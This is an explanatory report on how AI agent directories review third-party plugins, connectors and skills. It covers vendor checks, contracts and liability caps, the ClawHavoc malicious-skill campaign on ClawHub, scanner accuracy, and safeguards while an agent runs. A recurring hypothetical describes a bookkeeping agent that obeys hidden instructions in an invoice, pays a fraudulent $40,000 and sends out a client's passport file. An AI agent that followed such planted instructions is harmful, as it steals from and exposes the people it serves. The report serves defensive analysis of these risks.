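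OpenAI has also taken over part of the job of asking for confirmation. Under the 2023 rules, the bookkeeping vendor would have had to build the step where an employee approves a $40,000 payment. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose whether ChatGPT asks for confirmation every time, before any change, or only before important changes. A careless vendor can no longer leave out confirmation, though ChatGPT still relies partly on the vendor's labels to identify which actions change something.

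OpenAI has only partly solved the problem of one plugin influencing another. It forbids vendors to write descriptions that steer the model towards their own products, which would rule out Expedia's. The rule less clearly covers the description from AMZPRO, whose vendor presumably just wanted English product listings and didn't think about the rest of the conversation. Vendors' text still reaches the model, and there may be more of it since May 2026, when ChatGPT began reading general instructions from vendors' servers as well as descriptions of individual tools. Iqbal and colleagues had recommended isolating plugins from one another and controlling how they share information, which would give some protection even when a reviewer missed a badly written instruction.

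OpenAI can see little of what happens on a vendor's server, and the daily scans cannot show what a vendor does with data after receiving it. On its help page for GPTs, OpenAI tells users that it "does not audit or control" how outside services use or store their data, and advises them to use only services they trust.

The current rules forbid vendors to collect passwords and API keys, much as the rules for GPTs did in 2024. Review before listing at least gives OpenAI a point at which a person or program should read any request for these credentials and reject it.

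## What does a listing in an agent directory guarantee?

The firm's owner found the bookkeeping agent in the host's directory and probably assumed the host guaranteed it. A host's listing rules set out what a vendor must do to be listed and what the host checks, while its contracts determine who bears any losses. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish detailed listing rules, but their contracts leave nearly all the risk with vendors and customers. A listing is therefore some evidence that an agent works as described, but it gives the customer very few enforceable rights.

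### What OpenAI checks before listing

Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, every vendor must pass an identity check, and the directory displays the verified name. A vendor whose plugin connects to a server must also prove control of the server's web domain by posting a code that OpenAI supplies.

The vendor then supplies test material, including a login to a demo account with sample data, a video, and examples of five requests the plugin should handle and three it should decline. For an imaginary notes plugin, OpenAI's examples of requests to decline include one to transfer $100. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejection, including a login that doesn't work, answers that differ from the expected results, and answers containing personal data that the vendor's privacy policy doesn't mention.

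The vendor chooses and prepares the eight examples, and none has to involve a document with hidden instructions, so an honest vendor who had never heard of prompt injection could pass. OpenAI's reviewers can test more, but the company says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

OpenAI has stricter rules for the text that vendors write for the model. Each tool needs an accurate description of its purpose, when to use it and any side effects. A description may not ask for secrets, direct data anywhere the user has not authorised, override the host's safeguards or contain encoded instructions. The vendor must also list every operation as a separate tool. Without that rule, a vendor could get approval for a single tool called "run" and decide later what it does.

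Vendors must also attach tool annotations, labels that help determine when ChatGPT asks for confirmation. The labels show whether a tool only reads data, whether it could do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it can reach open-ended destinations such as the public web. Paying an invoice would count as irreversible. OpenAI's automated review checks for labels that don't match the tool, such as a payment tool marked read-only. OpenAI also warns vendors that annotations do not replace human confirmation of irreversible actions.

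Skills go through an automatic scan, and the vendor cannot submit the package until the required scans finish successfully.

The rules that matter most for the bookkeeping example are outright bans. OpenAI prohibits plugins from transferring money or processing government identifiers, and the client's passport contains one. Anthropic also refuses to list connections that transfer money. A ban on a whole category can protect customers better than a test, because no reviewer has to notice a subtle weakness. But the Coinbase plugin suggests that OpenAI makes exceptions. A business that wants automatic payments can also look outside the directory, since both hosts let customers connect a server that neither host has reviewed.

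### What Anthropic's labels mean

Anthropic calls a link to a vendor's MCP server a connector. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit one for listing, but in a company account only an owner can. Anthropic asks for the vendor's name, website and contact, and for links to documentation and a privacy policy. The vendor must also accept seven policy statements on subjects such as payments, prompt injection and data collection. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not require proof that the vendor owns the server's domain.

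A program then scans the connector for compliance with Anthropic's policies and, by default, lists it with the label "Community". A human reviewer checks every new package of skills, but only some connectors.

The written standard is the same for every connector. Anthropic rejects a tool that both reads and changes data, because Claude may run read-only tools without asking the user each time. It also rejects descriptions that tell Claude to call tools the user did not request, fetch instructions from elsewhere or promote a product. A program can easily detect a missing annotation, but confirming that a server's behavior matches its description is much harder to automate.

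Anthropic may later upgrade a connector to "Verified" after reviewers have tested each of its tools. Vendors cannot apply for this status. An automated assessment selects the listings that seem most useful to Claude's users. Reviewers therefore spend their time where it may help the most people, but a little-used connector to sensitive records could stay in the directory for years without a person testing it.

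Anthropic says a Verified connector passed tests of quality and compatibility and met the directory's policy at the time of review, but that verification "isn't a security audit or a guarantee" of how the connector will perform. In undated and apparently earlier versions of two help pages, *Connector verification* and *Connectors directory*, the company described Verified connectors as reviewed for security too.

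The new wording may describe the same limited check in a way that customers are less likely to mistake for a full security test. That helps customers who read the explanation, but many will see only a checkmark beside the connector's name.

The label also has little effect on what a connector can do. Only Verified connectors can show embedded web pages inside Claude, but a Community connector's tools otherwise get the same access as any other connector's. Anthropic lets Claude recommend any listed connector that seems relevant to the task during a conversation. Claude can therefore recommend a Community connector and then, before the user connects it, remind them that Anthropic has not reviewed it in depth.

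OpenAI's "Verified" badge has similar limits, and on either platform a customer could easily take the word to mean that the product is safe.

### What happens when a vendor changes something

OpenAI used to require a new submission whenever a vendor changed a tool's description. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, the developer jbrodriguez asked why a small change had not appeared in ChatGPT and learned that it needed new approval.

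Most of the review of listings is now automated. If the vendor of a bookkeeping plugin added a tool for deleting records, customers could not use the tool until it passed the automated checks. However, OpenAI acknowledges that changes to the vendor's own server program take effect before a scan can discover them.

Anthropic's rules for connectors are looser. Anthropic tells vendors they can add, change or remove tools on their own servers without resubmitting anything. An apparently earlier version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". However, a reviewer must approve any change to the tool names shown on the directory page. A vendor could therefore add the record-deleting tool while the directory page still showed the old list.

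Anthropic monitors connectors' traffic by counting the calls to each server and measuring errors and delays. It also gives the vendor a health badge based on the server's recent reliability. These figures show when a server keeps crashing, but not necessarily when it does the wrong thing. If the bookkeeping agent had used a connector, its $40,000 payment would have counted as a successful call.

### What the contracts promise

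OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025) make each vendor "solely responsible" for its app, including legal compliance, updates and customer support. OpenAI may test an app at any time but accepts no obligation to monitor it. If someone else brings a claim against OpenAI over the app, the vendor must defend OpenAI and cover its losses. The terms cap OpenAI's total liability under them at $100 and set no equivalent cap for the vendor. The vendor must promptly tell OpenAI about any security breach, but this clause does not require the vendor to tell its customers.

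Anthropic likewise accepts no duty to monitor listed software. Vendors must cover Anthropic for claims related to their software "or users' interactions with it", which seems broad enough to include claims caused partly by a customer's mistake. Vendors must also provide a way to report security weaknesses and must investigate the reports with reasonable care. The terms set no dollar limit on either side's liability.

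Microsoft's undated *AI Plugin Agreement* similarly makes the vendor alone responsible for the data its plugin returns and for ensuring that the data complies with the law. Microsoft can refuse to publish a plugin.

Customers accept separate terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that third-party apps are "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and that customers use them at their own risk. They tell customers, in capital letters, not to add an app unless they know and trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for customers' data once it reaches an outside vendor.

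OpenAI takes much the same position on agents it makes itself. It holds users of its personal agents, called dots, responsible for what the agents do and for supervising them. If a dot makes a mistaken payment, the user must take it up with the bank or payment company.

OpenAI verifies vendors' identities and gives some plugins a "Verified" badge, but it tells customers by contract that it has not verified third-party apps. These statements can all be true if "verified" means something different each time, though a customer would have to compare several documents to work that out.

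The customer contracts also limit how much a host could owe. For individuals, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap this at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees for the service. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set the same kind of cap, but with six months' fees. For businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set a general limit of 12 months' fees and disclaim responsibility for third-party features.

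In its May 2025 agreement for businesses, OpenAI also limited liability to 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. It disclaimed responsibility for third-party services, including their security failures. OpenAI has since revised its business terms, but the disclaimer was still there in July 2026, according to *No liability for Third-Party Services delays or failures* (2026), a record of the clause by the tracking service ConductAtlas.

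Both hosts promise to indemnify business customers against some claims, mainly claims that the AI service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property. Neither promise covers a fraudulent payment or a leaked passport.

These terms are fairly common among online services. ConductAtlas found a similar disclaimer of responsibility for outside services on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. Loyal Agents, a comparison of AI companies' terms, reports that xAI's consumer terms for its Grok assistant also limit liability to $100 or the fees paid. A small business is therefore unlikely to get much better standard terms by switching hosts, though a large customer may be able to negotiate its own.

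| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Verified person or business; proof of domain control for servers | Paid account and company details; no proof of domain ownership |
| Testing before listing | Automated scans, test account and eight examples; manual review possible | Automated scan for connectors; people test each tool for the Verified label |
| Rules on tool descriptions | Accurate, with no hidden instructions; every operation listed separately | Accurate, with no hidden instructions; reading and writing in separate tools |
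| Re-review after changes | Automated checks of tool changes; new review for skills and plugin details | No resubmission for connector tools; scan of each new package version |
| Removal | At any time, for any reason | At any time, for any reason |
| Appeal by vendor | Yes | None in the directory terms; an email address for escalations |
| Who indemnifies whom | Vendor covers OpenAI; business customer covers OpenAI for some claims; OpenAI covers business customer for some intellectual property claims | Vendor covers Anthropic; business customer covers Anthropic for some claims; Anthropic covers business customer for some intellectual property claims |
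| Host's liability cap: vendors | $100 | No figure |
| Host's liability cap: individuals | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Host's liability cap: businesses | 12 months' fees, with exceptions (May 2025 terms) | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities |

The appeal procedures are for vendors whose products a host has rejected or removed. A customer who thinks OpenAI should not have listed a plugin can report it, and OpenAI reviews such reports, but the listing rules give the customer no right to a decision.

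### Why hosts review products they won't answer for

Hosts have understandable reasons for checking outside software without guaranteeing it. They cannot see the program on a vendor's server, and the vendor may change it an hour after a reviewer approves it. They also charge customers roughly the same whether an agent suggests recipes or handles a company's bills. A host that promised to cover every loss would in effect be selling insurance without knowing the size of the risk, and would probably have to raise its prices or list far fewer products.

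Hosts may also worry that if they promise to review agents, they will be liable for problems they miss. Keeping review optional lets a host check as much as it likes without breaching a contract each time it misses something.

Critics can reply that customers are less able than the host to judge an agent's safety. OpenAI tells customers to add only apps they know and trust, but people use a directory largely because they don't know the vendors. Gabison and Xian note that buyers may also be poorly placed to spot defects. The host has the test results and can compare complaints from many customers. Bouzoukas argues that marketplaces should have minimum duties for this kind of software.

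Hosts also benefit from the trust their reviews create. OpenAI opens its rules for vendors by describing the plugin ecosystem as "built on trust". Anthropic called its directory "a trusted place to discover quality MCP servers" in an older help page. If that trust attracts paying customers, it seems reasonable to ask the host to bear some of the losses when that trust is misplaced.

The critics' case is strongest for the things a host controls. A host could promise to carry out the checks it advertises, to act on serious reports within a fixed time and to tell existing customers when it removes a product for security reasons. It could make these promises without guaranteeing a program it cannot inspect. Under OpenAI's customer terms, the company has "no obligation" to review apps, even though vendors must submit to review to be listed.

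Hosts still have a commercial reason to check carefully, because a public scandal could drive customers away. That incentive is weaker for small failures. If a twelve-person firm lost $40,000, the loss might never reach the news, and the host might never learn about it.

### Whom the contracts bind

A contract can divide losses among the parties that agreed to it, but it generally cannot take away the rights of someone who did not. The client whose passport leaked never accepted the host's terms, so the host's liability cap and the warning about using apps at one's own risk don't normally limit the client's claim. The client usually can't enforce the vendor's promise to the host to keep its product secure either, so the claim has to rest on grounds outside contract, such as negligence.

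An indemnity doesn't change this, because it covers the host's loss only as far as the vendor can pay. If a court orders the host to pay the client $30,000, the host must pay and then try to recover the money from the vendor. If the vendor has only $10,000, the host bears the other $20,000.

Contracts can, however, protect companies that did not sign them. OpenAI's terms for individuals extend its liability limits to its suppliers and licensors. If the bookkeeping host had a similar clause, a company that supplied the host's model might be able to rely on the host's liability cap if the firm sued. The clause would probably not help a company that supplied the vendor's model instead.

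A host may also accept responsibility in one contract and reject it in another. Under Apple's rule on plugins, OpenAI may have to answer to Apple for a plugin in ChatGPT's iPhone app while telling the plugin's users that OpenAI is not responsible. Those users aren't parties to OpenAI's agreement with Apple and probably can't rely on it.

The host's written terms may not fully settle its liability, even to its own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their liability only as far as the law allows, and their consumer terms acknowledge that some places forbid certain exclusions. Whether a court would enforce a particular clause depends on the country and on whether the customer is a consumer or a business.

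### What the bookkeeping firm could recover

If the firm's host uses terms like those OpenAI and Anthropic offer businesses, an ordinary claim against the host would be capped at 12 months' fees. At $300 a month, the cap would be $3,600, or 9% of the stolen $40,000. If the owner had used a $20-a-month personal account, the cap would be $240 under OpenAI's formula and $120 under Anthropic's.

The firm would first have to show that the host was liable at all, which would depend partly on which of the four arrangements was used. If the vendor's agent ran on the vendor's computers, the host would point to its disclaimer for third-party services. If the host's own model read the invoice and then called the vendor's payment tool, the mistake happened inside the host's service. That disclaimer would then be a weaker defence, and the host would rely on its warnings that AI output can be wrong and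 that customers must check it.

Whether the host showed a confirmation screen could also matter. In its May 2025 business agreement, OpenAI promised that its services would substantially match their documentation. If a host made the same promise, documented that it asks for approval before important payments, and then failed to ask, the firm could argue that the host had broken its contract. That may be the firm's best argument against the host, though the cap would probably still apply. If the employee did see the request and clicked "approve", the firm loses this argument, because the host's terms make the firm responsible for activity under its account.

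Other firms may have lost money to the same fake invoice, but they could have trouble acting together. Both hosts' business terms require arbitration, a private alternative to court, and Anthropic's also rule out class actions. A firm with at most $3,600 to gain from the host might decide a claim was not worth the legal fees. These terms would not normally stop the client from going to court.

The firm may have a better claim against the vendor. But the vendor made its promise to take responsibility for its product to the host, and the firm's rights depend largely on the terms it accepted from the vendor. Those terms may also cap the vendor's liability.

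If the client sued the host over the leaked file, the host could seek an indemnity from the vendor, but it might also seek one from the firm. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, a business customer must defend Anthropic against outside claims related to data the customer supplied, and the client's file would probably count. The duty does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the agreement or violation of the law. The 12-month cap does not limit this duty, so a firm that could recover no more than $3,600 from its host could owe the host much more for the same incident.

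## How many harmful agent extensions get past review?

The host promises the bookkeeping firm little in its contracts, so the firm depends heavily on how well the host reviews extensions. Most of the public evidence on how well such review works comes from ClawHub, an open directory of skills for the OpenClaw agent. Criminals published hundreds of malicious skills there in early 2026, and security companies and universities have studied it closely since.

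### ClawHub and the ClawHavoc campaign

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under another name. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) report in *ASTELD* that it became very popular at the end of January 2026, before the project had a security team or required skills to be reviewed. Users often let it run commands and read files, so a malicious skill can do a lot of damage.

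Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills.

The security company Koi discovered the attack and named it ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and software updaters. Others had misspellings of ClawHub as their names. The documentation looked professional, but it listed another program as a prerequisite, and that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. In most cases the user installed the malware, so the attackers didn't have to fool the agent.

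*Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills got in despite official vetting tools. That doesn't fit the earlier accounts. Antiy quotes Koi as saying that ClawHub had "virtually no security review mechanisms" at the time. The first wave therefore mostly shows what happens without review, and is little help in estimating how often review fails.

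ClawHub then added checks in stages. Steinberger introduced a reporting button, and the site automatically hid any skill that at least three users had reported. Later in February, ClawHub began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. *OpenClaw Turns to VirusTotal After Malicious Skills Expose Agent Security Gaps* (Verma, 2026) reported that ClawHub would automatically approve skills that VirusTotal found safe and put a warning on suspicious ones. OpenClaw's *VirusTotal Partnership* called the scanning "one layer" of defence. ClawHub has since added scanners from NVIDIA and the Chinese technology company Tencent, and an AI model that assesses the evidence and classifies the skill.

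Malicious skills kept getting through. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied ClawHub from February to May, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own system did most of the screening. On 17 May, an account published two skills that delivered the same malware as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi exposed the campaign. OpenClaw now tells users in *Security Audits* that the checks are "not a guarantee that a release is risk-free".

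### Why the counts differ

Four counts of malicious skills on ClawHub are in circulation, ranging from 76 to 1,184. The lowest comes from *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk.

| Malicious skills | Source | Date | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | About 1 February | Skills in the directory, out of 2,857 |
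| 824 | Koi | 16 February | Running total as the directory grew to more than 10,700 |
| 1,184 | Antiy | 5 February | Packages in ClawHub's historical archive, from 12 accounts |
| 76 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3 February | Skills that a person had confirmed as malicious, out of 3,984 |

Koi's first count is the best guide to what a visitor would have found at the time, when about 12% of the skills on offer were malicious. Its later count of 824 works out at under 8%, because the directory grew faster than the number of malicious skills Koi found. But 824 is a running total that probably includes skills ClawHub had already removed, so it doesn't give the malicious share of the skills people could still install on 16 February.

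Antiy's total is higher than Koi's even though Antiy stopped counting earlier. Antiy searched an archive that included removed packages, and it may have counted repeated uploads that Koi treated as one skill. Two accounts accounted for 1,067 of the 1,184 packages, or 90%, and many of the packages were probably near-identical. In *MALSKILLS*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered 597 malicious samples from the same archive, but only 100 remained after they removed exact copies.

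The Snyk figure is a minimum. Snyk's scanner found at least one critical problem in each of 534 skills, but the researchers did not have time to check them all by hand. They counted all versions of a skill as one, but counted copies under other names separately.

Some much larger figures include skills that nobody meant to be harmful. VirusTotal (2026) distinguishes deliberately malicious skills from badly made ones, which may, for example, ask for too many permissions or contain a password the developer forgot to remove. This distinction is easily missed when figures are cited. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk as having documented 1,467 malicious payloads, but in Snyk's technical report that figure is the number of skills with security issues, many of which were not malicious.

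None of these totals measures how many people the skills harmed. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* attributed almost 7,000 downloads to a single account, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download figures. A later campaign may have reached far more people. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

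### What scanners catch

Wang and colleagues built a scanner that first lists the sensitive things a skill does, such as reading a password file or sending data to a website. It then traces whether these steps connect, for example whether the password ends up in the data being sent. Finally, an AI model assesses whether the whole pattern looks malicious. In a test with 100 malicious skills and 100 popular, harmless ones, the scanner caught 92 of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones.

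The researchers then ran it on 150,108 skills from seven public directories, and it flagged 620. Two of the researchers examined each flagged skill separately, a third settled disagreements, and they confirmed 400 as malicious. About 90% of these stole data. Of the 400, 262 were in three directories that claimed to carry out security checks, including 230 in ClawHub, and nobody had publicly reported those 262 before. When the study appeared, the directories had not yet confirmed the findings.

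The 262 malicious skills are the clearest evidence that such skills get past review. We can't calculate the rate from them, because nobody knows how many others the directories' checks stopped.

ClawHub's scanners also often flag different skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners' results for 67,453 skills on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a second scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses an AI model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. At least one scanner flagged 53% of the skills. Of those, 82% had a flag from only one scanner, and just 468 skills had flags from all three.

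Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the directory, often because a skill had broad access to something sensitive, though the user may want it to have that access. One skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer got SkillSpector's highest risk score of 100, but ClawHub rated it clean.

ClawHub's AI model gave the final verdict "malicious" to 206 skills, or 0.3%, and called another 38% suspicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of the 206 and SkillSpector only 14. No scanner had flagged 50 of the 206, and for those the model relied on other information, such as where the skill came from. Koc and colleagues, most of whom work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, say that these verdicts are automated and not established facts. The study therefore measures agreement and can't show which scanner was right.

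*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Only 243 of the malicious skills came from real directories, and the researchers checked each of those by hand. Other researchers had written the rest as test cases. Most of the scanners use an AI model, and their results varied with the model. The table shows five of the scanners, each with the model that gave its best overall result.

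| Scanner | Directory using it | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own fixed rules | ClawHub | 92.6% | 0% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | ClawHub | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| NVIDIA's SkillSpector | ClawHub, SkillMD | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | SkillMD | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | None | 7.0% | 6.3% |

No directory used skill-vetter, the best scanner overall. In this test, ClawHub's fixed rules caught only 66 of the 886 malicious skills, but they never labeled a harmless skill malicious, so they may still be useful alongside other scanners.

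Some results are much worse than the averages. Yang and colleagues also tried skill-vetter on a further collection of skills that they had not used before. It missed about 71% of the malicious skills with the same AI model that had missed 7% in the main test, and about a third with a different model. When the researchers ran two of the scanners three times on one set of real skills, the verdicts changed for more than half of the skills, so the result of a single scan depends partly on chance.

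### Why written instructions are harder to screen

A scanner can check code for operations such as deleting files or opening a network connection because a line of code has a fixed meaning, but the meaning of a written instruction depends on the skill's purpose and on how an agent will interpret it. "Send the customer file to the accountant" is an ordinary step in a bookkeeping skill but a serious warning sign in a recipe skill. A list of forbidden phrases would block legitimate skills and miss harmful ones that used other words.

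Instructions to an agent may look suspicious in a document such as an invoice, but a skill consists of instructions, so their presence doesn't show that it is harmful. Li and colleagues add that a skill's author doesn't have to make a binding declaration of what the skill will access. The original ChatGPT plugins had to list their operations, so a reviewer could compare the list with the plugin's behaviour.

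AI models help because they can take context into account. In one collection that Yang and colleagues used, the harmful behaviour appeared mainly in ordinary language. Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% of the malicious skills with fixed rules alone and 96.8% with an AI model added. But AI models also make errors of judgement. In most of the cases that AI-based scanners missed, they had detected the harmful behaviour but rated it as minor or dismissed it. False alarms often involved passwords and other credentials. One scanner blocked a telephone-call skill for sending an access key to the company that had issued it, which is how customers normally sign in.

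Running a skill in a closed test environment can provide better evidence than reading it. Hossain and colleagues run skills that already look suspicious, and call one malicious only if they record it doing something harmful. This method misses any harmful behaviour that the test doesn't trigger. Koc and colleagues consider such testing the most accurate method, but expensive to use on a whole directory.

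### What the error rates mean in practice

A scanner's usefulness also depends on how common malicious skills are. Suppose a host lists 10,000 skills, and its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, rates close to those Wang and colleagues' scanner achieved in their small test.

If 1% of 10,000 listings are bad, there are 100 bad listings and 9,900 good ones. The scanner catches 90 of the bad listings and misses 10. It also flags 5% of the good ones, which is 495. The host receives 585 alarms, and only 90 of them are correct.

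If 12% are bad, roughly the share Koi first found on ClawHub, the same scanner looks far more reliable.

| | 1% of listings are bad | 12% of listings are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad listings | 100 | 1,200 |
| Bad listings caught | 90 | 1,080 |
| Bad listings missed | 10 | 120 |
| Good listings wrongly flagged | 495 | 440 |
| Total alarms | 585 | 1,520 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 15% | 71% |

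In the directory with more harmful listings, most alarms are correct, but 12 times as many harmful listings get past review. A host that reports highly accurate alarms may therefore just have a lot of malware.

Real scans don't follow this arithmetic exactly. If Wang and colleagues' scanner had wrongly flagged 5% of the skills in the seven directories, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms, but it raised 220. The small test had only 100 harmless skills, all popular, and they may have been unusually hard for the scanner to judge. The scanner may also have missed a larger share of malicious skills in the directories than in the test, in which case the true number is well above 400.

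### Automatic blocking or human review

At a 1% rate, a host that automatically blocked every flagged listing would reject 495 harmless listings to stop 90 harmful ones. Many of the honest vendors it rejected would complain or leave. If a person spent half an hour checking each of the 585 alarms, the work would take about 290 hours, or seven weeks full-time. That seems affordable for a large company, though perhaps not for a volunteer project. The scanning itself can be very cheap. Yang and colleagues estimate that skill-vetter, using its best model, would cost about $12 for 10,000 listings.

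Human reviewers make mistakes too. Someone who sees five or six false alarms for every real one may start approving flagged listings out of habit. Reviewers also see only the listings the scanner flags, so they can't catch the 10 bad ones it missed.

A host could automatically block any skill that contains known malware or breaks a rule that almost never produces false alarms. It could hold other serious cases until a person has looked at them, much as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for skills with critical findings. Holding a skill delays an honest vendor by a few days, but that may be far less harmful than letting a customer install a password thief. The host could also have a person check every listing that can move money or read sensitive records, such as the bookkeeping agent, even if the scanner finds nothing.

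Publishing suspicious skills with a warning is the easiest option and probably the least effective. ClawHub's system rated more than a third of its skills as suspicious, and people are likely to ignore a warning they see so often.

### Does ClawHub's record predict that of a curated directory?

The share of malicious listings differs widely, even among open directories. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub, or about 0.6%, but seven among 30,789 from another directory, Skills.sh, or about 0.02%. Differences in security checks may explain part of the gap, but attackers may also have preferred ClawHub because OpenClaw was popular and had extensive access to users' computers.

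A curated directory should do better against mass uploads. OpenAI verifies the identity of everyone who submits a plugin, and Anthropic has a person review each new package of skills. Either requirement would have made it hard for two accounts to publish more than 1,000 malicious packages within days. These checks might not stop a patient attacker who publishes one convincing product, or who buys a trusted one from its developer, as happened with browser extensions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found critical problems in 13.4% of all the skills they examined, but in none of the 100 most popular skills on Skills.sh. They warn against using these figures to compare the two directories, since the most popular skills in any directory are probably better than the rest.

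The scanners' weaknesses are more likely to carry over to curated directories, because those directories must screen the same mixture of code and written instructions. Each alarm is also less reliable when fewer listings are bad. If only 0.1% of 10,000 listings were bad, the scanner in the example would catch nine of the 10 and raise about 500 false alarms. Even a well-run directory therefore needs human reviewers to check which alarms are real.

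Counts of malicious skills would not include the bookkeeping agent, because its vendor was honest. The agent's weakness was that it read documents from strangers and could also send money. Snyk's scanner looks for both features, and found the first in 17.7% of ClawHub's skills and the second in 8.7%. It rates each feature as a medium risk, because plenty of useful software needs it.

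## Whose safeguards apply while the agent is running?

The bookkeeping agent opens the false invoice three weeks after the host's original review. Anything that protects the firm at that point has to work while the agent is running. The model provider, the vendor, the host, the firm and the employee each control only part of that protection.

### From the invoice to the payment

The agent opens the email and passes the invoice, including the hidden paragraph, to the model. Here the firm depends on the model provider, which can train the model to ignore instructions found inside documents. But the provider trains one model for all its customers and doesn't know that this firm would normally phone a contractor before paying into a new account.

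Training can fail even in products from large companies. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported that prompt injection could expose customer data through Salesforce's own agents without anyone clicking anything.

The vendor can add instructions, such as telling the model never to accept payment details from an email. It can also write filters in ordinary code, which does not follow hidden instructions. One filter might delete text that is invisible to a person reading the page. Another might compare the account number with the one the firm last used for this contractor, and stop the payment if they differ. Either would have prevented the $40,000 payment, but the first doesn't catch visible instructions, and the second doesn't work for a contractor the firm has never paid.

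If the model treats the false debt as real, it calls the payment tool. When the host's own model makes the call, it goes through the host's software before reaching the payment service. The host can refuse a call that exceeds the agent's permissions, or hold it until the employee confirms.

The firm, as deployer, set its own limits weeks earlier. Microsoft lets a customer's administrator view an agent's data sources and actions, choose which employees may use it, and block or remove it. A twelve-person firm probably has no full-time administrator, so the owner would make these choices, perhaps in a few minutes on the day of installation.

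The employee may then get a last chance to refuse. After that the money moves, and only logs and an emergency shut-off remain.

| Stage | Safeguard | Who controls it | How it could fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the invoice | Training to ignore instructions in documents | Model provider | The wording is unlike anything in the training |
| Agent prepares the payment | Instructions and filters | Vendor | The vendor never thought of hidden text |
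| Agent calls the payment tool | Permission limits and confirmation prompt | Host | The permissions allow payments, and no prompt appears |
| Before the agent starts work | Administrator settings | Deployer | The owner allowed access to both money and client files |
| Before the money moves | Approval | User | The employee clicks without checking |
| Afterwards | Logs and shut-off | Host, vendor or both | Nobody looks for nine days |

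The same protection needs to apply again when the agent sends the client's file, because that is a separate action. A rule about payments doesn't cover the file, and an email with an attachment looks much more routine than a $40,000 transfer.

Layered safeguards don't fail independently. If they did, four safeguards that each stopped 90% of attacks would let only one attack in 10,000 through. But a model that has accepted the false debt will probably describe it to the employee as an overdue balance, so the same mistake that defeats the training also makes the approval request look genuine.

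### When each party relies on another

The vendor may assume that a good model already resists prompt injection, while the model provider expects anyone who builds a payment agent to add filters. Both positions are reasonable, because the provider cannot know what every agent will do and the vendor cannot retrain the model. But an attack can still succeed if neither has tested the model with the agent's payment tool.

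Vendor and host can leave a similar gap around the confirmation prompt. The host relies partly on the vendor's tool annotations to decide when to show one. Suppose a vendor's "complete invoice" tool updates the books and also releases the payment, but the vendor labels it as an ordinary change. The vendor expects the host to ask before any money leaves, but the host treats the action as bookkeeping and may not ask.

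Administrators may also rely on information from the vendor. Microsoft tells them that the ready-made agents in its catalogue are "already built and verified", but an agent's certification page may contain only the publisher's attestation, in which the vendor describes its own practices.

The host sees least when the agent runs on the vendor's servers. It may see only the employee's request and, later, a message that the agent has paid the week's invoices. If the vendor also holds the firm's access tokens, its server can contact the payment service directly. The host then can't show a confirmation prompt before the payment, so the vendor would have to build one.

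### How much can the user's approval prevent?

Host terms that make users responsible for supervising their agents depend on a person approving each step, which can take hours a week to do properly. Suppose the firm receives 30 invoices a week, and for each one the agent asks permission to open the attachment, update the books, reply to the sender and pay. An employee who spends ten seconds on each of these 120 requests finishes in 20 minutes, but checking them properly, at two minutes each, would take four hours.

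By the end of the third week the employee will have seen 360 requests, and every one before the fraud may have been harmless. People tend to stop reading requests that are always harmless. The employee would then click through the request for $40,000 as quickly as a request to open an attachment.

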